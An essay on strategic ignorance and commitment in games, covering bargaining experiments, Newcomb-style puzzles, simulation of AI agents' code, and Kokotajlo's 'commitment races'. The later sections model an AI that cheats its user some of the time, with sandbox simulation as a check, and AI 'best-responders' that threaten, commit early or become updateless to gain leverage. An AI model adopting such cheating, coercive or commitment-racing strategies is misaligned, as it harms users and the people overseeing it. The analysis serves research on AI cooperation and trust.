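In Taneva and Wiseman's model, a designer prepares a private message for each player, and the players choose at the same moment whether to look at their messages or ignore them. These choices are public and final, and the players act after seeing them.

In the paper's main example, a government agency wants to buy an internet connection. It needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and can issue a report that lets bidders tell which one. A small company can invest in either solution before bidding, or not invest. A large company only decides whether to bid high or low. Payoffs are listed with the small company's first.

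| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small company invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small company doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small company invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution, because that is best for it whatever the large one bids. The large company therefore bids low, and each gets 1.

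Now suppose the small company shows that it hasn't read the report, for instance by submitting its bid before the report comes out. Investing would be a blind guess worth 1.5 on average against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one. Not investing is worth more in both cases (2 and 0), so the small company doesn't invest. The large company's best response is to bid high, and each company gets 2. The agency loses out, because it wanted low bids and the right solution.

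The three conditions apply here too. If the small company skips the report without the large one noticing, the large one bids low, and the small one gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by reading. The same happens if the small company refuses the report after the large one has bid low. If the small company could refuse in public and then read the report anyway, it would respond to a high bid by investing in the right solution and get 3. The large company would foresee this and bid low.

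Another of their examples supports Kokotajlo's view that refusing to look is a commitment. Speculators are deciding whether to attack a currency that is equally likely to be weak or strong. One attacker can bring down a weak currency, but a strong one takes at least two. To prevent attacks, the designer sends everyone a reassuring message whenever the currency is strong and half the time when it is weak. Speculators who receive this message put the chance that the currency is strong at two thirds, which is just enough to keep them out. If a joint attack on a weak currency pays each of them 2, they average 0.5. But if one speculator publicly refuses the message, his best choice is to attack, whatever the others do. His refusal therefore commits him to attacking, much as a locked steering wheel commits a driver to his course. The others know this, so they join him, and everyone averages 1.5.

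Refusing to look works less well when the other players know enough to punish it. In one of Taneva and Wiseman's games, a player can raise his payoff from 1 to 1.5 by ignoring his message, as long as the other player is also uninformed. If the designer tells the other player everything, there is an equilibrium in which the first player gets only 1 by ignoring his message.

The option to refuse information can even leave every player worse off. Taneva and Wiseman prove this with a game between two identical players, in which a message that reveals all the facts would produce the best outcome for both. But each gains by ignoring it, because an informed opponent responds much more favourably to a player she knows is uninformed. Both therefore ignore the message and get less than if they had been unable to refuse it, even though the designer of the message aims only to maximise their combined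 payoff.

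## Do people choose not to know?

The companies and speculators in Taneva and Wiseman's model refuse a message whenever refusing benefits them, because they can work out how everyone else will react. Real people may not manage this, because turning down free information looks foolish, and in most of daily life it is. Several economists have paid volunteers to play such games to see whether they would turn down information that would hurt them.

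### Learning to look away

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, describe in full the most direct test, a demand game in which the second player can commit not to see the first player's claim. They ran it in 2006 with 254 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each student played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round. After every round, both players learned what the other had claimed and whether the second player had looked. A hundred points were worth 20 Danish kroner (about $3.60), and students earned an average of about $31, including $9 for turning up.

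Each student played one of four versions:

- In the visible version, the second player decided whether he would see the first player's claim, and she learned his decision before making it.
- In the hidden version, he also decided first, but she didn't learn what he had decided.
- In the late version, he decided only after she had made her claim.
- In the version with no choice, he always saw her claim.

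A second player who visibly refuses to look at the first player's claim can hope for an even split. In the hidden and late versions, his refusal can't affect her claim, so he should look at it.

In the visible version, more than 60% of second players looked in the first round, but fewer than 15% did towards the end. The average over all rounds was 29%, compared with 82% in the hidden version and 89% in the late version. So people did turn down free information, but mainly when the other player would know about it.

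The table gives average claims and earnings in points.

| | First player's claim | First player earned | Second player earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible version, he didn't look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Visible version, he looked | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden version, he didn't look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden version, he looked | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Late version, he didn't look | 59.5 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
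| Late version, he looked | 59.5 | 46.3 | 34.6 |
| No choice, he always looked | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

The second player earned about 15 points more by openly refusing to look than by looking. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the second player's earnings after looking as 34.6 in the text but 31.2 in the table, and only 31.2 fits the two players' total earnings. After a visible refusal, the first player claimed exactly 50 in 343 of 382 encounters, and the pair reached agreement in 356 (93%). When the second player chose to look, they agreed in 120 of 158 encounters (76%).

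The first player earned about the same when the second player looked at her claim (45.9) as when he didn't (46.1), although in theory she should take nearly everything once he can see it. Almost all of the 15 points he lost by looking went to nobody, because her larger claims caused more bargains to fail.

Second players who secretly refused to look did worst. They claimed 49 on average against first players who were claiming 60, so their claims often clashed, and in the hidden version they earned 12 points less than those who looked. But their refusal may have helped other second players. Poulsen calculates that a first player's most profitable claim was 60 when every second player could see it, but only 50 in the late version, where about one second player in nine didn't look and usually claimed half.

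Choosing to look may also have put second players at a disadvantage. In the visible version, a second player who chose to look was in formally the same position as one who had no choice about looking, yet the players agreed less often (in 76% of encounters, compared with 84%). Poulsen suggests that first players took this choice as a sign that he would accept a greedy claim. They did claim more on average (63 rather than 60), but the difference could be due to chance.

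### Why did it take so long?

Most second players made the right choice from the start in the hidden and late versions, but many needed several rounds in the visible version. Poulsen attributes this to people's habit of treating information as good, which serves them well nearly everywhere else but which they have to unlearn here.

The students seem to have learned to refuse the information partly by trial and error. Poulsen and Roos found that second players were more likely to refuse if their earlier refusals had paid well, while their earnings from looking had no clear effect. In most of the statistical models, refusals also became more common over time even after allowing for past earnings, which Poulsen and Roos attribute to a growing understanding of the game. The students had 15 attempts and saw the result of each, but somebody who faces a single important negotiation gets no practice,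 so the first round is probably the better guide to what she would do.

A desire for fairness may also have helped. Refusing to look led to an even split, so a second player who wanted equal shares had the same reason to refuse as one who wanted more money. First players didn't seem to resent the refusal. They claimed more than 50 in only five of the 382 encounters in which the second player had visibly refused.

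People may find the lesson harder in a more complicated game. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms could each choose their output in an early or a late period. Choosing early was best whatever the other firm did, yet a substantial share of participants waited, and that share fell only slowly. They had to work out how the two outputs determined their profits, which is harder than seeing, in Poulsen and Roos's game, that a claim of 80 points out of 100 leaves 20.

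### Turning down a greedy claim

The students in Copenhagen played very differently from how they would if they cared only about points, in which case the first player would claim 99 and the second would accept 1. In the version with no choice, about 22% of second players who saw a claim of 65 claimed more than the remaining 35, so both players got nothing. The share was 32% for a claim of 70, 35% for 75 and 70% for 80.

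Because of these refusals, the first player earned less on average by claiming 80 points (0.3 × 80 = 24) than by claiming 65 (0.78 × 65 ≈ 51).

Poulsen and Roos attribute the refusals to the same sense of fairness that economists see in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. Responders often reject small offers. A second player who turned down 20 points gave up about 72 cents to stop someone else from getting $2.88, and he evidently thought this was worth the money. If his payoffs include the satisfaction he got from refusing, he was still choosing his best response. Looking still hurt him, but he kept about a third of the sum instead of a hundredth.

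People who can make commitments also tend not to commit as strongly as they could. Poulsen describes an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which a responder in the ultimatum game could hire a delegate to answer for him, and the proposer could see how the delegate would be paid. The responder could have paid the delegate only if she brought back nearly all the money, which would have given her a reason to reject anything less. No responder did this. Most paid the delegate more if she brought back a larger share, and responders got 48.8% of the money on average, compared with 39.2% without delegates.

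In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) gave the responder a more direct way to commit. He set the smallest offer he would accept, and at the same time the proposer decided whether to see that minimum, for free, before making her offer. If both cared only about money, she would look and offer his minimum, so he would demand nearly everything. She couldn't protect herself by refusing to look, because he set his minimum without knowing her decision.

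*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports that a third of proposers nonetheless chose to stay uninformed and offered half. More proposers looked at the responder's minimum in later rounds, but most who looked would not offer more than half, even when the responder had demanded more. When proposers could see the minimums, responders raised them by much less than the theory predicts. An earlier version of the study, Poulsen and Tan (2004), reports that the chance to look reduced proposers' earnings on average, raised responders' earnings and wasted more of the money. The effect on proposers was small because some didn't look and most of the others wouldn't yield.

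### Ignorance as an excuse

In the demand game, refusing to look works because the second player then can't adapt. Conrads and Irlenbusch studied a different advantage of not knowing. People may forgive an unfair offer from someone who didn't know it was unfair.

They ran their experiment in Cologne with 592 participants, each of whom played once. The proposer offered the responder one of two options, and if he rejected it, neither got anything. The first option always paid the proposer more, €6. A random draw decided whether it was also the better option for the responder or left him with only €1. When it left him with €1, the second option would have given them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knew the result of the draw, but the proposer's knowledge varied. Responders stated which options they would accept before they learned what the proposer had offered.

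| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted the unfair option |
|---|---|
| She learned the draw automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| She couldn't learn the draw | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| She chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| She chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| She didn't know, but might have tried to find out | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| He couldn't tell whether she had looked | 8 of 16 (50%) |

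The fifth row comes from a version in which an attempt to look failed half the time, so the responder couldn't tell a failed attempt from deliberate ignorance. When the proposer's attempt succeeded, 8 of 20 responders accepted the unfair option, the same 40% as in the third row.

Responders seem to have been more lenient toward deliberate ignorance than toward a knowingly unfair offer, although Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected them to treat the two equally badly. An unfair offer earned proposers who had chosen not to look €3.50 on average (58% of €6), and those who had looked €2.40. But the smaller group had only 12 responders, and the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is a little stronger when the responder couldn't be sure that the proposer's ignorance was deliberate. It is stronger again in a follow-up question to the 35 responders whose proposer had looked. Fourteen of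 them accepted the unfair option, and 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who hadn't looked, although they had no money at stake in that answer.

About a quarter of proposers chose not to look when the responder would learn of their choice, compared with 12% when he wouldn't. Some proposers therefore probably avoided looking because the responder would find out. One wrote that she chose not to look so that she would have an excuse for her unfair offer. Her reasoning differs from that of Schelling's parachutist with the broken receiver, whose partner has to walk because she can't argue with him, whether or not she forgives him. The Cologne results support Schelling's conclusion that ignorance can help a bargainer, but they don't test his explanation.

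People also avoid information when they have nobody to influence. Conrads and Irlenbusch took their design from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), whose participants divided money with someone who had no power to refuse. About three quarters chose a fair division when they could see what the other person would get. When they had to click a button to find out, about half didn't click. Ignorance let them take the larger amount without having to think of themselves as unfair. So an experimenter can't assume that a participant who declines to look is thinking strategically.

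Ignorance does not always help in bargaining. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which negotiators offered less when they knew the other person didn't know how much money there was to divide. Knowing the sum would have helped the other person recognise a bad offer.

### Paying to look

In theory, charging the second player even a small amount to see the first player's move can remove the first player's advantage, although there is also an equilibrium in which she keeps it. Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, tested this in a market game by varying how much the follower had to pay to see the leader's choice. According to Poulsen's summary, followers paid less often as the price rose, but leaders kept their advantage when the price was low.

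The players' behaviour didn't match the mixed equilibrium either. It fits better with *The Fragility of Commitment*, a later theoretical paper by the same economists, which shows that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational.

People may pay for more information than they should. In *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, Gehrig, Güth and Levínský let proposers buy information about what the responder would get by rejecting their offer, and found that proposers bought too much of it in every version. This is further evidence of the habit Poulsen saw in the early rounds in Copenhagen. But responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought the information, so it was more valuable when responders knew the proposer had it.

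Seeing a commitment can also help. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995), which Poulsen also describes, a peasant decided how much to invest and a dictator taxed the proceeds. When the dictator had to set the tax rate before the peasant invested, he chose a lower rate, the peasant invested more, and the pair realised twice as much of the possible gain. A peasant who refused to look at the tax rate would have lost this benefit.

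### Choosing not to know which game it is

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people would turn down free information about the game itself. They showed each pair of participants two games and asked each person separately whether she wanted to know which one they were about to play. Each person learned the other's decision before they played. Across three settings, the players' interests agreed in both games, conflicted in both, or agreed in one and conflicted in the other.

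Participants recognised that giving up the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their choices agreed with what the theory predicts for rational players. The danger was the same as in the card-guessing game, where openly looking at the card changes how the other player guesses. So people can apparently see the disadvantage of being known to know something even when, as in this experiment, there is no commitment to a greedy claim that they could avoid learning about.

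### Small stakes and a ready-made blindfold

The sums in these experiments were small, which probably matters most for the refusals of greedy claims. Rejecting 20 points cost a student in Copenhagen less than a dollar. If the same share of a house price or a year's wages were at stake, fewer people might refuse, and first players who knew this could claim more. The experiments may therefore understate how much a person could lose if the other player knows they looked.

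The comparison between visible and hidden refusal is less open to this doubt, because the stakes were the same in both versions. Only the first player's knowledge of the refusal differed, and that changed the second players' choices considerably. It is harder to argue that students are unusual in responding to this difference, though they may have understood why it mattered faster than other people would.

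The experimenters also made refusing much easier than it is elsewhere. In Copenhagen, the computer told the first player that the second had refused and enforced the refusal, so he never had to convince her that he wouldn't peek. Poulsen deliberately set aside the question of how people commit, to study whether they would use a means of commitment they already had. Since only the second player could refuse, the students never faced the dilemma of two drivers who both put on blindfolds.

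The demand game also has an obvious outcome, an even split, when players can't see each other's claims. Nearly nine in ten second players who visibly refused to look claimed exactly half, as did nearly nine in ten of their partners. Chicken has no equally obvious outcome, so the 15-point gain is poor evidence of how much a blindfold would help a driver in that game.

A best-responder in Kokotajlo's sense would probably lose more by looking than the second players in Copenhagen did. Those who looked still kept about a third of the points, largely because first players had reason to fear that they would reject anything much worse. First players facing a best-responder that cared only about points would have no such fear and no reason to stop at 63.

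## Can thinking harm an agent in the same way as looking?

In the Copenhagen experiment, a second player who refused to look did not know the first player's claim, because the computer hid it from him. Refusing to look protects you less when you can work out the other player's claim for yourself.

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both multiplying 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you know what the one on Venus shows, even if no signal could have travelled between them yet. You could also learn what both show by doing the multiplication yourself. You can learn a decision in the same way if it follows from a procedure you understand. If you have a copy of the other driver's program, or even a good knowledge of her character, you may be able to work out, without seeing her wheel,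 that she will go straight.

Being able to think more can't harm someone who is deciding alone. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine a safe that holds a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells you nothing about the secret, but you would pay a lot for them because they cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. A faster computer is valuable for the same reason. Thinking may take more effort than it is worth, but a person deciding alone can always leave the computer off.

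### Moving logically first

You move logically first if another agent predicts your choice and adapts to it, regardless of who acts first in time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates the advantage of moving logically first with a demand game. A person and a machine have 10 to share, and each writes down a whole number as a claim. The machine predicts the person's claim perfectly, and the person knows this.

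She reasons that 9 is safe, because the machine will foresee that she writes it and its best response will be to write 1. She writes 9 and the machine writes 1. She can't predict anything in detail, but she gets nine times as much as the machine, which can predict everything. Even if the machine had sealed its answer an hour before she wrote hers, she would still have moved logically first, because its answer depended on its prediction of hers.

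The machine's own ability lets it see her claim. She can't be tempted to revise the claim in response to the machine's answer, because she can only work out that answer from her own claim. She therefore doesn't need a steering lock or a bet with a third party.

As with looking, the harm depends on her knowing about the prediction. Suppose she is equally likely to write 4, 5 or 6 when she doesn't know she is being predicted. Without a prediction, the machine does best by writing 4, which is always compatible with her number. If it secretly predicts her number, it writes 6, 5 or 4 to match and gets 5 on average. If she knows that it predicts her, it gets 1. Compared with not predicting, the machine therefore gains 1 on average if it predicts in secret but loses 3 if she knows.

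### Agent Simulates Predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher found a similar difficulty in a problem that has no greedy rival. Vladimir Slepnev posted the problem on LessWrong in 2011 as "Agent simulates predictor". It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

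Usually the predictor is much cleverer than the agent, but in Drescher's version the agent has more computing power. It can simulate the predictor in full, while the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the closed box is full.
2. It now treats the contents as settled, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one.
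3. The predictor doesn't need a detailed simulation to foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent known to be too weak for the first step, and otherwise inclined to take one box, would have got $1,000,000.

An agent this powerful could do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected, but it has no motive to. Once it has worked out that the closed box is empty, it would get nothing by taking only that box. So there is still reason to assume that the prediction will be right.

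The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* examines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both reason by formal proof. The agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing, and never proves that it would pay $1,000,000. The post says that taking both boxes may be defensible here, because the agent's formal system can't show that the predictor's is consistent, but it still calls the one-sidedness of these proofs worrying.

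### The argument over "stupid winners"

In August 2009, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a better thinker should ever do worse, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post outlining timeless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the result of the calculation it is performing, including every copy and simulation of that calculation. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, the agent considers only what its own act would cause.

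Dai began with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. You submit a program to play against programs that follow Yudkowsky's theory. Each of those programs is equally likely to play another of its own kind or yours. They know which theory your program follows, and they can't change their own.

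If your program follows causal decision theory, it will always defect. The other programs calculate that they will average 2.5 by cooperating, since their own kind will cooperate too, but will get only 1 by defecting. So they cooperate, and your program gets 6. If you had submitted a program that followed Yudkowsky's theory, they would all have cooperated and yours would have got 5. Yudkowsky responded that the other programs might defect whenever you submitted a defector, to discourage you from submitting one. He listed the question of who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem.

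Dai proposed that the order of decisions depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B in effect decides first. The stronger thinker therefore decides second, and in Chicken the second player gives way. Dai called the result "stupid winners" and said he would feel better if someone could explain why it was reasonable. He also wondered whether he was like a person who takes both of Newcomb's boxes and asks why the fools who take one keep getting rich.

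Yudkowsky didn't accept that his theory had this result. He argued that more computing power should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always use less of it, and that more knowledge should never harm it either, because it can always follow the strategy it would have followed without it. He thought that if an agent would regret becoming cleverer, its way of deciding must be faulty.

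Dai objected that an agent's decision to compute less may be correlated with its opponent's, so that both compute less and neither gains. Dai also objected that the opponent may not believe the agent has made this decision, because the opponent is too weak to simulate the agent and check. A player known to lack computing power seems to have the advantage without having to prove anything.

Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant, because simple games take very little computation and a player too weak for even that couldn't use his theory at all. He also argued that if both sides want to move logically first, probably neither will. Another suggestion in the thread was that they might randomise, as players do when neither can go first.

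### Can a strong thinker pass for a weak one?

Yudkowsky's principle resembles Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation, and it has the same problem in games. The machine in the demand game can write 5 even after predicting that the other player will write 9, but it then gets nothing, because she wrote 9 expecting it to write 1. To do better, the machine has to be an agent that ignores such predictions, and she has to know this before she chooses.

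The second requirement is harder to meet. A machine that promised not to predict her would gain by breaking its promise once she had relied on it, and she can't inspect its reasoning. The machine is like a driver whose blindfold slips off easily. She needs no such promise from a pocket calculator, because everyone knows it can't predict anyone.

Dai's point about correlation depends on what the agents do when they decline to think. Suppose two identical machines each decide not to predict the other. If each then writes 9, on the chance that the other will adapt, both get nothing. If each defaults to an even split, both get 5, and the correlation does them no harm.

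So the principle is better read as a standard for designing agents than as a fact about all of them. A cleverer agent has every option that a duller one has, but others may treat it differently. A best-responder fails the standard. Updateless agents, which act on the policy that looked best before they received their information, are one attempt to meet it.

### When the predictor wins

Yudkowsky had said that moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage and had asked for counterexamples. One reader offered warfare, where an army that can foresee the enemy's moves while hiding its own has the advantage. The reader also offered haggling, where a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price each want the other to name a figure first.

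Dai also raised the example of rock-paper-scissors. Yudkowsky replied that he could still move logically first by adopting a rule, such as playing rock against scissors, and then simulating his opponent. But the rule is useless if the opponent bases his move on a calculation that Yudkowsky can't complete. Dai took this as more evidence that the logical order of moves depends on who can simulate whom.

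The thread then turned to two programs that can read each other's code, have equal computing time and can't generate random numbers during play. Each can protect itself by starting from a number picked at random beforehand, scrambling it repeatedly until time has almost run out, and turning the result into a move. Each can read the other's starting number in the code, but neither has time to repeat the other's scrambling as well as finish its own.

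Whether a predictor gains or loses depends on how its best response affects the player it predicts. If she has a move that makes giving way the predictor's best response, she gains from being predictable and the predictor loses. The predictor gains if its best response to every move she could make is to beat her.

| Game | Predicted player's best plan | Predictor's best response | Who gains from open prediction |
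|---|---|---|---|
| Demand game | Claim 9 | Claim 1 | The predicted player |
| Rock-paper-scissors | None is safe | Play whatever beats it | The predictor |
| Deal that depends on trust | Keep her word | Trust her | Both |
| Venture that depends on a secret | Stay out of it | Nothing left to take | Neither |

### Paying to simulate

The last two rows come from work on AI agents whose source code others can run. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some utility to find out exactly what the other will do, and then best-responds.

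In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI invest it. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it cheats, she loses everything and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, the company would cheat often enough that she keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose that she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first. There is then an equilibrium with these features:

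- The AI cheats 7% of the time. Trusting it blindly would cost Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 in thefts, which is exactly what the simulation costs, so she is willing to do either.
- Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. A cheating AI therefore brings the company $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, which is what an honest one earns.
- Alice makes $16,250 on average and the company makes $25,000.

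If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent. But the AI would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. In some games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second could bind herself to a single action in front of the first. With some exceptions where payoffs are tied, simulation adds an equilibrium to these games that is better for both players, provided it takes few enough resources. The company wants Alice to know what its AI will do, because she will do business only with an honest one.

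But simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, after which one of them locks her share behind a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it and steal her money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. So he doesn't try, and they start the business. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and never joins the business, so both of them lose the 100 they would have earned.

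The simulator can lose even if simulation is free and he doesn't have to use it. His payoff comes first in this table.

| | She plays left | She plays right |
|---|---|---|
| He plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| He plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for her whatever he does, so without simulation she plays left and he plays down, which gives him 2 and her 1. If he is going to simulate her, she compares his best responses to her two moves. He would respond to left with down, which gives her 1, and to right with up, which gives her 2. She therefore plays right, and he gets 1 instead of 2.

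The old outcome remains an equilibrium when simulation is free, but only if he is certain that she will play left. If there is any chance that she will slip and play right, simulating is better for him than playing down blindly. If somebody pays him even a little to simulate, the old outcome is no longer an equilibrium. He would like to use less of his ability, as Yudkowsky recommends, but he can't give her a reason to believe that he will.

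In Chicken, if one driver is paid to simulate the other, the only remaining outcome is the one where the simulator swerves. Kovařík and colleagues say this can be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have reached. With the payoffs used here it can't be good, because this outcome gives him 1 and the other equilibria give him 2 or 4.

Simulating the other person can help a couple who want to spend the evening together but have different favourite restaurants. Each gets 2 if they eat together at their own favourite, 1 if they eat together at the other's, and nothing if they end up apart. If they choose blindly and randomise, they often miss each other and each average only two thirds. If he can simulate her, she goes to her favourite and he follows, which gets him 1.

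### Predicting only the odds

These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action. If an AI uses an unpredictable source of randomness, simulating it might reveal only the probabilities of its actions. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make simulation useless for building trust.

In their version of the investment game, each side earns $20,000 if the AI is honest, but a cheating AI takes all of Alice's $100,000. She will trust any AI that is honest at least five times in six (about 83%), because she then at least breaks even on average. The company therefore has no reason to submit an AI that is honest much more often than that. But with an AI this close to the limit, Alice's average profit is too small to cover even a $2,000 simulation. She stops simulating, so the company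 no longer has any reason to be honest, and she then keeps her money in the bank.

Cooperation returns if Alice can trust the AI with less. Suppose she has a safer arrangement that earns each side $10,000 if the AI is honest and costs her only $25,000 if it cheats. She then puts in the full amount only if the AI is honest at least 88% of the time. The company wants her to put in the full amount, so it can't lower its standard as far.

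In the resulting equilibrium, the company mostly submits an 88% honest AI and occasionally one that always cheats. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise takes the safer arrangement. If simulating costs $2,000, she makes about $3,400 on average and the company makes about $17,000.

The paper also proves that learning the odds never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. But learning the odds can be better for both than learning the exact action. For example, if a partner can predict only that a password will be randomly generated, the password stays secret and the business with the shared profits can go ahead.

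In both papers, only one side can simulate. In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players together watch a simulation of themselves, and the simulated players may be watching a simulation of their own. Since neither player can tell whether the current round is the real one, this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Any possible outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself can then be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are fair and others are lopsided, so joint simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

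### When thinking has a price

Computation takes time and money, so thinking less might seem to be an advantage. Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) extends game theory to players who choose programs to play for them and care about how much computation those programs use. Such games can lack an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that randomising reduces a player's payoff slightly compared with always playing the same move. Anyone who randomises could then do better with a fixed move, but an opponent could beat any fixed move. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium always exists if randomising doesn't reduce payoffs and the players can compute the relevant probabilities.

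In Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), each player submits a program that can read both programs. Her payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps her program takes and δ is slightly less than 1, so she gets nothing if her program never stops. If δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps barely reduce the payoff, but a trillion steps reduce it by nearly two thirds.

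In one of Fortnow's games, each player names a whole number and the higher number wins $100, or the players split the money if they tie. The game has no equilibrium in ordinary game theory, because a player can always name a higher number. In Fortnow's version, each player can submit a program that names 1 if the other program matches it. If the other program doesn't match, it simulates that program and names a number one higher. Nobody gains by submitting a different program, because a different program will either lose or run forever, so the players share the money almost equally.

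Fortnow proves a similar result for a wide range of finite games, provided that the penalty for thinking is small enough. In the demand game, the result implies that two programs can share the 10 almost equally. Each program claims 5 if the other matches it. Otherwise, it simulates the other and makes the claim that leaves the other with the least. Here that claim is all 10, so a program that claims 9 gets nothing.

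These programs predict each other and still don't end up with 1, because they are not best-responders. Soares and Fallenstein's machine lost its share because it both predicted a greedy claim and always adapted to it.

But such an arrangement can collapse if thinking lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Fortnow describes a game in which one player can get her highest possible payoff immediately by making a fixed move. She has no reason to spend even a few steps reading the other program, so an agreement that relies on her reading it fails. Vardy's follower likewise had no reason to pay even a cent to confirm what she already believed.

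### How predictable are today's AI models?

To move logically first, an agent has to be predictable, and language models already are to some extent. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions that seven frontier models made in games. Given a model's choices in five to ten situations, the paper's forecasting method accounted for about half of the variation in its choices in new situations on average, and 70% at best. This is far from the perfect prediction in the demand game, and much less accurate than running a copy of the model.

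The study is also relevant to Dai's worry about correlated choices. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves, so they seemed to respond to the correlation rather than the other player's identity. But models from different families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. So the choices of two models from different developers may be less correlated than each model would expect if it assumed the other reasoned as it did.

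*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers agents that influence one another without any causal contact, and argues that such interactions could matter a great deal. A related comment on LessWrong warns that a language model that cooperates merely because it expects others to reason as it does may be exploited by models that don't. To avoid this, it would have to predict the other model well enough to tell whether that model will cooperate in return.

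## Why would an agent want to commit before it has thought?

If you can learn what a rival has committed to just by thinking about her, you can't stay ignorant by refusing to look. You might instead commit before you have thought long enough to find a reason to give way. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that many agents would want to do this, and that the results could be disastrous for all of them. He calls this a commitment race because each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

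### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about best-responders, which Kokotajlo describes as both "bullies" and "cowards". A best-responder doesn't care what happened in the past, so it will threaten you if it expects you to give in without retaliating. For the same reason, it will give in to your credible threats, unless it thinks that this would invite too many more.

The argument needs five premises, some about the game and some about the agents.

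| Premise | What it is about | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Binding yourself can make giving way the other side's best response | The game | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Everyone would do better if they all thought for longer | The game | A game with nothing left to work out |
| Agents can bind themselves, and others can find out | The agents' abilities | A buyer whose bet the seller can get cancelled |
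| An agent gives way to commitments it has learned of | The agents' character | A student who turns down 20 points out of 100 |
| An agent commits if it expects others to give way | The agents' character | A person who thinks threats are wrong |

If all five premises hold, each agent gains by committing early, although they would all gain if everyone waited. The premises about games are hard to dispute, at least for Chicken. Most of the disagreement is over the premises about agents. Yudkowsky, for example, denies that a sufficiently clever agent would give way.

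Kokotajlo pictures each agent moving along its own timeline, learning about other agents and making choices as it goes, and giving way at every point to the commitments it has learned of so far. Committing early, like moving logically first, therefore doesn't depend on the calendar. Suppose one AI system commits on the day it starts running, while another has already spent a year working out what kinds of AI system people might build and hasn't yet committed. The newer system is ahead in the race if the older one has foreseen its commitment and will adapt to it. Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other's commitments, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed in the post, and then neither can adapt.

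An agent can therefore be under pressure to commit even if it knows of no rival. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest when others can observe an agent's thoughts and act on them, because the agent then can't bluff. He also expects best-responders to want to become updateless as soon as possible, since adopting a policy and sticking to it whatever they learn is like making many commitments at once.

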